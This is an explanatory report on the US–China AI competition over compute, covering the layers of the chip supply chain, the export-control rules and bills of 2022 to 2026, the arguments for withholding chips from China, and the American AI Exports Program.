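# The US–China AI race and whether compute supply-chain partnerships give lasting advantage

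## The AI compute supply chain and the policies built on it

The "US–China AI race" is the two countries' competition to develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from AI accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations and used by the thousand in data centres. American companies design the best of these chips, and Chinese companies have trouble getting them, largely because the US government restricts their sale.

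US administrations have tried to turn this position into an advantage over China in two ways. They withhold compute through export controls, which are legal limits on what a company may sell, ship or make remotely available to a foreign buyer. They also try to supply the rest of the world with American chips, cloud services and models, so that other countries build their AI on them. Some critics reject the idea of a race, but all sides are arguing about the same supply chain. Whether it can give anyone a lasting advantage depends first on who holds which part.

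### From ore to model

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which bills now before Congress would keep out of China, depend on a series of layers that policymakers call the AI stack. The layers run from minerals and energy through chips and cloud services to models and applications.

China is strongest at the bottom of the supply chain, in minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy. Some of these materials, such as tungsten, molybdenum and rare-earth magnets, go into the machines that make chips. Others are needed further along the chain. Germanium, a by-product of zinc, is used in the core of fibre-optic cable, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more of that cable than an ordinary server rack. China produces about 79% of the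 world's germanium, and in 2023 it restricted exports of germanium and gallium in response to American chip controls.

Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory. Its engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out billions of transistors. Firms in the United States and partner countries have a monopoly on this software, on photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a factory print a circuit on silicon, and on the most advanced chipmaking tools. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Several steps in this part of the chain are chokepoints, meaning that they have so few suppliers that those suppliers can stop others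 from completing them.

TSMC, in Taiwan, then fabricates the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Manufacturers call each generation of their process a "node" and label it in nanometres; a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits. China's best producer, SMIC, works with Huawei at 7 nanometres. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity below 7 nanometres as Huawei and SMIC have at 7. TSMC and Samsung are moving most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below.

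An AI accelerator's logic die depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the die from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea hold roughly 85% of the world HBM market, and Micron in the United States holds the rest. American rules now ban HBM sales to China, so Huawei will need a domestic source once its stockpile runs out. The most likely supplier, ChangXin Memory Technologies, was aiming to mass-produce an older generation of HBM in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to do so unproven. A shortage of memory could therefore limit China's output of finished accelerators even if its factories produced plenty of logic dies.

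The next step is advanced packaging, which places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a common base and connects them. TSMC also does most of this work for Nvidia, which adds to the dependence on Taiwan.

The finished accelerator goes into a server in a data centre, which also needs power, cooling and cable. Most buyers are American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which use the chips themselves and rent them out. In 2022 and 2023 American AI firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms, and by 2025 they were spending ten times as much. Developers then train models on the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers they control. The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, mostly publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

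US companies design American AI chips and supply some of the tools used to make them. The logic chips come from Taiwan, most of the memory from South Korea, the lithography machines from the Netherlands, and a good share of the minerals from Chinese refineries. Washington can still restrict where many of these foreign products go, because they contain or depend on American technology.

### Who leads each layer

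Rhodium Group tried to measure the whole AI supply chain because it considers American debate too focused on chips, cloud and models, where the United States does well. Its eight-layer stack also includes energy, telecoms networks and devices. It compares China with a "G7+" bloc made up of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

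The index turns market shares into scores from 0 to 4. It scores individual products, averages those scores for each sublayer, and then averages the sublayer scores for each layer. The semiconductor score, for example, is the mean of the scores for manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication.

| Layer | Who leads | A figure behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China supplied about 90% of world growth in cobalt, graphite and rare earths since 2020 |
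| Energy | China leads | By 2030 China could power 280 GW of data centres running US hardware, over twice the US projection |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | Foreign toolmakers hold about three quarters of the market inside China |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | The US held 75% of world AI compute in April 2025, China 15% |
| AI models | Parity | Chinese models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months since 2023 |
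| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio sales outside China and the G7 since 2018 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China made 47% of smartphone exports in 2023, against 50% in 2017 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | All but one of the software-subscription firms earning over $1 billion a year are in the G7+ |

Rhodium Group itself corrects the energy row for hardware efficiency. Huawei's flagship system draws 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same computing, so if China had to rely on Huawei's hardware, its 280 GW would be equivalent to about 110 GW. Even that would be enough to match the American total in 2030, so China is constrained by chips rather than electricity.

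The index is a useful corrective to claims of general American dominance, but it is less useful for judging which side could hurt the other, because an average hides dependence on a single essential product. A hypothetical bloc that scores 4 on two inputs and 0 on a third would average about 2.7, yet its factories would stop if a rival withheld the third input. The germanium market is tiny, so its weight in an average of market shares is a poor guide to how losing germanium would affect a data-centre programme.

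Treating the G7+ as one bloc is also a simplification. The label "G7+ dominant" in semiconductors applies to the United States only while Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands act with it, and Rhodium Group acknowledges that these governments differ in their approach to China. Rhodium judges that China is the only single country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all eight layers.

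### The policies, 2022 to 2026

US controls on chip exports rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, passed during Donald Trump's first term, but the current policy dates from October 2022. That month, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, in coordination with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*.

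Later rounds of controls mostly closed gaps in the first. The rule that took effect on 17 November 2023 changed the performance thresholds that decide which chips need a licence and made exporters report sales of some chips just below those thresholds. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so that Chinese firms could not avoid the controls by taking delivery through foreign subsidiaries. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the changes. A round in December 2024 added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

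In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers for buying American AI chips. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the second tier and objected to a policy of keeping them a generation behind. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. They never had to, because that month, under the second Trump administration, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, though it did not formally withdraw them. The 2023 licence rule for Chinese-owned firms stayed in force throughout, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, and BIS reminded exporters of it in guidance of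 31 May 2026.

US policy then put more emphasis on selling AI abroad. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which proposed exporting American AI as complete packages, and the president signed Executive Order 14320 to set up a programme for doing so.

Two decisions in one week of December 2025 show how inconsistent US policy had become. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an accelerator one generation older than Blackwell, to approved customers in China. On 12 December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The European Union signed in June.

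A rule of 15 January 2026 put the H200 decision into effect. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that BIS had previously presumed it would refuse export licences for such chips, but would now judge them case by case. An exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, that production for China will not take factory capacity from them, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product (Federal Register, 2026). The computing performance an exporter sends to China also may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

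The US tightened its controls again in the autumn of 2026. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which gave them the compute without any chip crossing the border. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS (2026) says the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on "the physical shipment of sensitive American technology". The rule also requires licences to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that chips sent there may end up in China, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Singapore is on the list even though it is one of the seven founding signatories of Pax Silica. Morrison Foerster's *BIS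 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule in detail.

Congress wants to go further, and to take some of the discretion away from the president. Three bills would do this:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and bar the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to keep track of their chips after sale, as a defence against smuggling.
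- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China more kinds of chipmaking equipment. In the form that Rhodium Group described in the summer, it also aimed at spare parts and servicing, without which the machines already in Chinese factories would slowly fail.

Their sponsors have attached all three to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The defence bill's passage was in doubt at the time. The House passed an early version by only 216 to 212, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

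A smuggling scandal changed the chip bills' prospects. American prosecutors have been examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped divert Nvidia's chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions about the matter in the Senate in early December. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to strip a similar measure from the defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that this time Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills, and they went into the House's final text.

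As of 9 December 2026, none of the three is law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the defense bill's text on 8 December and that the House could vote on it within the week. The Senate and the president would also have to approve it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new version of the MATCH Act is softer than the original but would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. H200 sales remain possible case by case.

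### What "advantage" can mean

People who defend these policies often speak of American "advantage" without saying which of three things they have in mind.

A capability lead means having more capable AI, or more compute, than a rival at a given time. The United States has one. On an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from more than 50 tests, every model to set a new high score since 2023 has been American.

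Leverage is the ability to change another government's conduct by threatening to cut off something it needs. China demonstrated this in October 2025, when it announced that any magnet containing at least 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium, and any product containing such a magnet, would need a Chinese licence to cross any national border. Beijing then postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with Washington. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce such a rule at scale but thinks that threatening to use it against selected targets may be enough.

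A supplier's market position is its share of sales and the revenue and customer habits that come with that share. Nvidia has a strong position in accelerators, as Chinese firms do in smartphones and drones.

Technical leadership, market position and the power to threaten other countries don't always go together, and Chinese open-weight models are the clearest case. They lag behind the best American models, yet in 2025 they accounted for 41% of model downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, against 31% for American ones. Those downloads give China only a partial market position, because they bring in little direct revenue. They also give Beijing almost no power to threaten anybody, since users can keep a model they have downloaded whatever China does. Whether China appears to be winning therefore depends on whether one looks at downloads or test scores.

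Any of the three counts as lasting only if it survives after others have had both the time and a reason to find a substitute. A rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop on average, by an International Energy Agency estimate, so China's hold on these minerals through 2030 would be weak evidence that it will last until 2040. The reason to find a substitute usually comes from the threat of losing access. Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy inferior Chinese tools while they could count on getting the best foreign ones. Rhodium Group finds that since mid-2024, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China have shrunk by about 3% a year, while those of the top five Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36% a year. The United States still has real leverage because China's factories depend heavily on foreign equipment, especially for lithography, but those factories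 now have a strong reason to reduce that dependence.

A policy that strengthens one kind of advantage can weaken another. Nvidia's H200 sales in China strengthen its market position, but they also give Chinese developers more compute to narrow the American lead in capability. If Washington blocks those sales, it protects the lead but leaves the customers to Huawei.

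## The case for keeping advanced compute from China

Supporters of export controls would rather protect the American lead in capability than Nvidia's market in China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, made a well-known statement of their case in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released models that came close to the best American ones in some respects and cost less to train, which raised the question of whether the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, answered that they mattered more than before. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest here, but former officials and the sponsors of the 2026 bills make much the same argument. It has four premises:

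1. More compute produces more capable AI. This is an empirical claim about how models improve.
2. The best compute depends on a few companies in the United States and allied countries. This is also empirical, and the supply chain bears it out.
3. Governments can make those companies withhold it from China. This is partly a matter of law and partly an empirical question about smuggling and allied cooperation.
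4. The resulting lead makes democracies safer, or buys them time. This combines a forecast with a value judgement about who should hold powerful AI.

### From compute to a lead

Amodei links compute to capability through scaling laws, which describe how models improve steadily as developers use more computing to train them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods lower these costs, so if a technique doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million. Amodei guesses that such advances cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, which would make DeepSeek's low costs roughly what one would expect. He also argues that developers put the savings into training better models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce their demand for chips.

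If China has a tenth of the American compute and both sides find the same efficiencies, China stays roughly 20 points behind on these figures. But if costs fall fourfold a year, China reaches today's American level in about 20 months, even if its supply of compute never grows. By Amodei's own numbers, then, a chip shortage delays a given capability but doesn't prevent it.

The scaling premise could also fail. Haydn Belfield (2024) relies on it too in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, algorithms improved significantly, or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

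Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official, calls compute China's "principal chokepoint". He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

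Whether governments can keep chips out of China is less certain. Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Feith has since cited an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Amodei put the cost of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, and at that price per chip the smuggled compute would be worth some $13 billion. The smuggling is probably a sign that the controls hurt China, as Feith says, but it also suggests that more chips get past them than Amodei expected.

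The sponsors of the 2026 bills want to close such gaps. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 in January. The act would give Congress oversight that Lawfare compares to its oversight of arms sales. Feith supports the act partly because it would also speed up exports to trusted allies.

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both countries would have such systems. Amodei fears that China would then direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead in AI and much else. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, he thinks this temporary lead might become lasting.

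In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply chain, keep adversaries away from it, and share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition. He says the goal is to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, and that people living under those governments should still get the medical and scientific benefits. Feith also worries about surveillance. He argues that AI lets a state track and coerce individuals far more than twentieth-century dictators could, and that Beijing might export such systems.

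A shortage of chips may also limit what China can sell abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese companies have had to reserve their limited output for customers at home. Its *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) therefore warns that large sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would both speed up the country's own AI and free Chinese chips for export. Other supporters of restrictions value a US lead mainly for the time it might give developers to make AI safe.

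Even if these forecasts are right, the conclusion depends on trusting the United States and its allies with the lead. Amodei and Feith justify that trust by citing elections, courts and other limits on power in democracies, and China's human rights record. The argument is much weaker for anyone who doubts that those limits would hold once a government had such powerful systems.

### How American law applies to foreign machines

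Washington can claim authority over where Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools go, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. This treats a foreign-made item as subject to American export law if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. For an ASML machine bound for Shanghai, the process would be as follows:

1. The Commerce Department looks for an American connection. ASML may have used American software or technology to make the machine, or made it in a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of American technology.
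2. If there is a connection, the department can write a regulation that brings such machines under American export law when they are going to particular countries or buyers.
3. ASML then needs an American licence to ship the machine, even though it never enters the United States.
4. Washington can refuse the licence. If ASML ships anyway, it breaks American law and risks penalties and the loss of American supplies.

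A separate test, the de minimis rule, covers foreign products that contain American parts. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would apply both tests very broadly, covering foreign products with any American content and those containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. Modern chipmaking tools contain many chips, so the Act would cover nearly all of them.

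Washington still needs its allies to enforce the authority it claims. The factories, shipping records and many of the engineers are in the Netherlands and Japan, where American investigators depend on local help. The two governments could retaliate, or tell their companies not to comply. Over time the companies could also replace American parts and technology, which would weaken the legal basis for American control. The MATCH Act itself describes a diplomatic agreement as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

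Feith's clearest example of a successful control is the US agreement with the Netherlands to keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China. The two countries have worked together on this since 2019, and Feith credits the effort with keeping China from making the most advanced chips at scale.

The allies' rules differ for less advanced equipment. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service advanced equipment in the Chinese factories under American controls. The Netherlands and Japan let ASML and Tokyo Electron service such equipment there, including machines the companies could no longer sell to those factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Feith argues that this undercuts American toolmakers while China still gets the tools and support it needs. He adds that American companies also use loopholes to sell to China, such as exporting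 from plants abroad.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Feith thinks controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than any other export controls, because finished chips give China compute today while the equipment lets it make its own chips later. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act's sponsors want to put ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same restrictions as their American competitors.

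The Senate bill of April 2026 would set a deadline for diplomacy with allies. Within 60 days of the law taking effect, the Commerce and State Departments would have to list the equipment and factories it covers. By day 150 they would have to certify, for each allied country that makes such equipment, either that it had adopted matching controls or that diplomacy had failed. If they certified failure, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction over that country's tools. A single waiver could add up to 90 days if the ally was taking verifiable steps towards its own controls. The department could lift the American controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its rules.

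The bill would impose two kinds of controls. Countrywide controls would ban sales of some tools to anyone in China, except existing factories that foreign companies own and run. The ban would cover tools that China cannot make well enough, or cannot make in large enough numbers to meet 75% of current demand from China and the other countries of concern. Facility controls would block almost all items subject to American law from going to China's advanced chip factories and to any facility of companies such as Huawei.

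The facility controls would also cover servicing, which the bill defines to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. If an ally refused to restrict these services, its companies would need an American licence to provide them, and US policy would be to deny it. The same rule would apply to spare parts.

*USMCA Enters Annual Review*, by the market research firm TrendForce, explains that lithography, etching and deposition machines need regular calibration, replacement parts and help from the manufacturer's engineers. Without these, a factory could make fewer chips, and more of them could be defective. TrendForce thinks Chinese factories might stockpile parts or hire other maintenance companies, but doubts that outsiders could fully replace the original suppliers on the most advanced machines. A servicing ban could therefore reduce the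 output of equipment that China has already bought, which a ban on new sales cannot do.

Lawmakers have since narrowed the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes an amended version that banned only immersion lithography machines countrywide, the kind SMIC uses to make its 7-nanometre chips. It still restricted servicing and spare parts for five named companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

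### Whether controls push China to build its own chips

Critics object that export controls create the Chinese competitors they are meant to prevent. If Chinese companies can't rely on foreign chips and tools, they will buy domestic ones, and the revenue will help domestic suppliers improve.

Feith replies that Beijing chose self-reliance long before the 2022 controls. China came to dominate or master high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without facing comparable American restrictions. He argues that selling China more chips and tools would subsidise its effort to replace them. Beijing's response to the H200 gives him some support. China had received none of these chips by April 2026, months after Washington allowed their sale, and Feith suggests that some Chinese officials may want to make the country's developers use Huawei's chips. This evidence is limited,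 though, because the controls had already given Beijing a reason to distrust American supply.

The argument that Beijing would have sought independence anyway explains what the government wanted better than it explains what companies did. Chinese factories kept buying foreign tools through years of official calls for self-reliance. The controls may still have hastened independence by giving domestic suppliers customers they would otherwise have lacked.

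The MATCH Act's sponsors also want to slow the substitution. Their bill treats Chinese toolmakers as covered facilities, so foreign companies could not supply them with components made with American technology. That might considerably delay a Chinese replacement for ASML's machines, which need many specialised parts. It would also give Chinese companies a reason to develop those parts themselves.

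### Keeping the option of an agreement

If controls delay China without stopping it, much depends on how the United States and its allies use the time. Belfield proposes that they build the most advanced AI together, in a partnership between governments and companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC and OpenAI. The partnership would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, allies share the costs, and partners get different levels of access.

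The partners would first commit to buying the next generation of chips and use them to train one advanced model. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips first, or only, to the partnership, and this access would attract private developers without a ban on their own projects. A related proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would also use chips as an incentive, by letting countries import the most advanced ones only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

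Belfield compares the allied project with private and national ones on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. Allies would expect a say and a share of the benefits, while Washington would probably want to keep the final decision. The allies' control of essential parts of the supply chain would give them some bargaining power, because they could threaten to build a joint project without the United States.

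Belfield would exclude China from the partnership because he considers the risk of espionage too high. He thinks the partnership could still be a basis for agreements with China. Its members would already need to tell one another when a large training run would start, how much compute it would use and what the safety tests found. They could share some of this with Beijing and allow inspections, much as nuclear powers do under arms control treaties. Belfield argues that keeping export controls preserves the option of using the chip supply for other purposes later, such as discouraging unsafe AI development.

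That option loses value as China develops substitutes, and it may take too long to use. Belfield says institutions like these could take years or decades to build, whereas Amodei expected the decisive systems by 2027. China might also refuse to wait. Belfield warns that a rival that expects to lose can accept American dominance, seek an agreement or threaten to escalate, possibly with cyberattacks, blockades or military strikes. Keeping chips from China could therefore strengthen Washington's negotiating position but also make Beijing more likely to choose confrontation. Belfield proposes offering China credible reassurance that the project does not threaten it, which export controls alone do not provide.

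## The case for making other countries customers of American AI

Other American officials are more concerned with whose AI the rest of the world uses than with how far China's AI lags. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, has summarized this view as "Winning the AI race = market share." AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a critical commentary, quotes this statement and similar ones from two other presidential advisers.

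Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, cites Huawei, which sold 5G telecoms equipment to much of the world. He says other countries passed over Western equipment because the United States "was not able to create the environment and the packages" needed to export it. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks China is doing the same with Huawei chips and DeepSeek models. He warns that unless American AI is as easy to buy, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world".

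Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, approaches the matter through diplomacy. His office runs Pax Silica and was promoting its expansion in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Jensen Huang made the commercial case for years as head of Nvidia, arguing that America is better off if developers everywhere, including in China, build on Nvidia's platform rather than Huawei's. Nvidia would profit from that policy. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, according to *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (PBS News, 2026), and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

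Two Washington think tanks explain the reasoning in more detail in *The Closing Window to Win, Part I* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) and *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* (America First Policy Institute).

### From a chip sale to a lasting lead

Put together, these statements and papers make a causal chain with six links:

1. American companies sell AI chips abroad before China has enough of its own to offer.
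2. Developers who use the chips learn CUDA, Nvidia's software layer.
3. They build models and applications that work best with it.
4. Switching to another supplier becomes costly.
5. The revenue pays for the next generation of American chips and models.
6. Rivals are left with too few customers to reach the scale they need to compete.

CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for other kinds of calculation, is the best evidence that something like this can happen. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free library of ready-made functions for building neural networks, and never write CUDA code themselves. When a program multiplies two large tables of numbers, PyTorch passes the job to CUDA routines that Nvidia has tuned for its own chips.

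A team that moves to Huawei's chips loses those routines. Its engineers have to work with Huawei's software, check that their models behave as before, and rewrite any code they had tuned by hand. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes the export strategy, accepts that Huawei's less mature software makes training considerably slower and more expensive. But PyTorch also runs on other companies' chips, so a program written in it is easier to move than one written directly in CUDA.

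The America First Policy Institute argues that free software strengthens this hold. PyTorch attracts developers because it is free, and gives them a reason to buy Nvidia's chips, on which it works best. LangChain, a free toolkit for building AI agents, similarly leads developers to OpenAI's paid service, which it uses by default. The institute expects such habits to spread until American companies hold most of the world market at every layer of the stack. But CUDA ties developers only to Nvidia's chips, which can run any company's models.

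The institute also worries that China could build the same kind of hold. In 2025 Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, began shipping phones with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba built in. The institute says more than 40% of Africa's smartphone users now have a Chinese model as their default. This supports the view that people tend to use whatever comes with the product, but selling more Nvidia chips in Africa would not change which model a phone maker installs.

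The institute cites mobile phone standards as a historical example. Around 2000, the European standard, GSM, was competing with an American one, CDMA. CDMA was technically better, but GSM's backers persuaded more companies to adopt it, and it had over 90% of the market by 2014. On this reading, the United States could have the best AI and still lose if other countries standardise on something else. The analogy is weaker for AI models, because a phone has to use the same standard as its network, while two companies can use different models and still do business.

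The Foundation for American Innovation argues that switching suppliers is costly, pointing to goods that customers rarely replace, such as data centres and government software. Whoever sells them first may face no competition for years. The foundation says that when Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020, removing it was going to cost $650 million and take seven years. Britain went ahead anyway, so the example also shows that a government with a strong enough security motive will leave a supplier it has come to depend on.

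The foundation expects the winner of the world market to earn revenue to invest in better algorithms and more compute. It also expects political leverage, like that the United States already has in cloud computing, and cultural influence if American AI applications become as popular as Instagram. Anton Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* adds a "flywheel effect", in which wide use of American systems helps their makers improve them.

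Figures for the whole chip industry give some support to the argument that foreign sales fund American research. According to the America First Policy Institute, the United States accounted for about 19% of world chip demand in 2024, but American companies had about half the world market and made about three quarters of their sales abroad. Without foreign customers, they would have much less to spend on research. However, these figures cover every kind of semiconductor. Most buyers of AI accelerators are American cloud companies, so Nvidia depends less on foreign customers than the industry average suggests.

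The last link is the hardest to establish, because China's home market is very large. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks Chinese companies will probably produce AI chips in competitive volumes eventually, and that domestic demand will help them grow quickly. It therefore argues that American companies should use a "closing window" to win customers while Chinese companies still cannot make enough chips for their own country. Leicht also thinks a serious Chinese export offer is a few years away. If that is right, the United States has time to sign up customers, but Sacks's picture of China already supplying the developing world is premature.

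The chain also depends on buyers accepting dependence on America. The Institute for Progress (IFP) observes that most governments want American technology without that dependence, and that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to buy from both the United States and China. It advises American officials to stop talking about "dominance" abroad. Customers have more reason to keep a second supplier when Washington openly presents lock-in as the goal.

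### How the American AI Exports Program works

Supporters of exports complain that China backs its technology companies abroad while the US government has given American ones little help. A 2025 review by the Foundation for American Innovation found that the US Export-Import Bank's programme for countering Chinese exporters had supported five deals for AI applications, worth $8 million in total. The International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in poorer countries, had approved $27 billion of projects since 2019, only one of which, worth $300 million, was for computing infrastructure.

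The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant to change this. The Commerce Department invited proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The administration has since begun replacing the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, so the program is now called the American SI Exports Program.

Companies apply as a consortium. DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026) explains that each consortium must name one "anchor member" and may include foreign companies, within limits. The anchor must be organised under American law and have its main place of business in the United States, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations. Chinese companies and technologies may not take part, according to the full title of Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American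 AI Exports Program* (2026).

The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, requires a package to cover five layers:

- hardware designed for AI
- data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare the data that models use
- AI models and systems
- security for those models and systems
- applications for a particular sector or task, such as healthcare or farming

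This requirement applies to "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that offer the same package to many countries. They don't need a buyer when they apply, according to the Federal Register notice. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one deal and needs to supply only the layers that deal requires, according to Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The secretary of commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the secretaries of state, war and energy and the White House science and technology office.

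The International Trade Administration (2026) announced on 6 July that companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected and described the contest with China as one that "America has to win" (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). On 16 November the department approved the first 33 consortia. American commercial diplomats then present the packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Every approved consortium gets government advocacy abroad, priority in export licensing and priority access to federal finance, whether or not it has found a buyer, according to the American AI Exports Program website. Applications for on-demand deals were due to open on 30 November.

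Even after approval, the government's help is discretionary, and a consortium can still fail to get a licence, a loan or a customer. A "full-stack" package also need not involve shipping any chips to the buyer. The package from Salesforce, an American business software company, runs on its own cloud system and combines its data tools, AI models and agents with models from other developers. A government that bought it would be renting a service, whereas the market-share argument starts from chip sales.

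Federal finance could come from three agencies. The Export-Import Bank guarantees loans, which lowers the buyer's borrowing costs. DFC invests alongside private companies and insures them against political risks such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency, with a 2026 budget of only $87 million, pays for feasibility studies. The America First Policy Institute calculates that the Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion left to lend in September 2025 and that DFC may invest up to $205 billion over six years.

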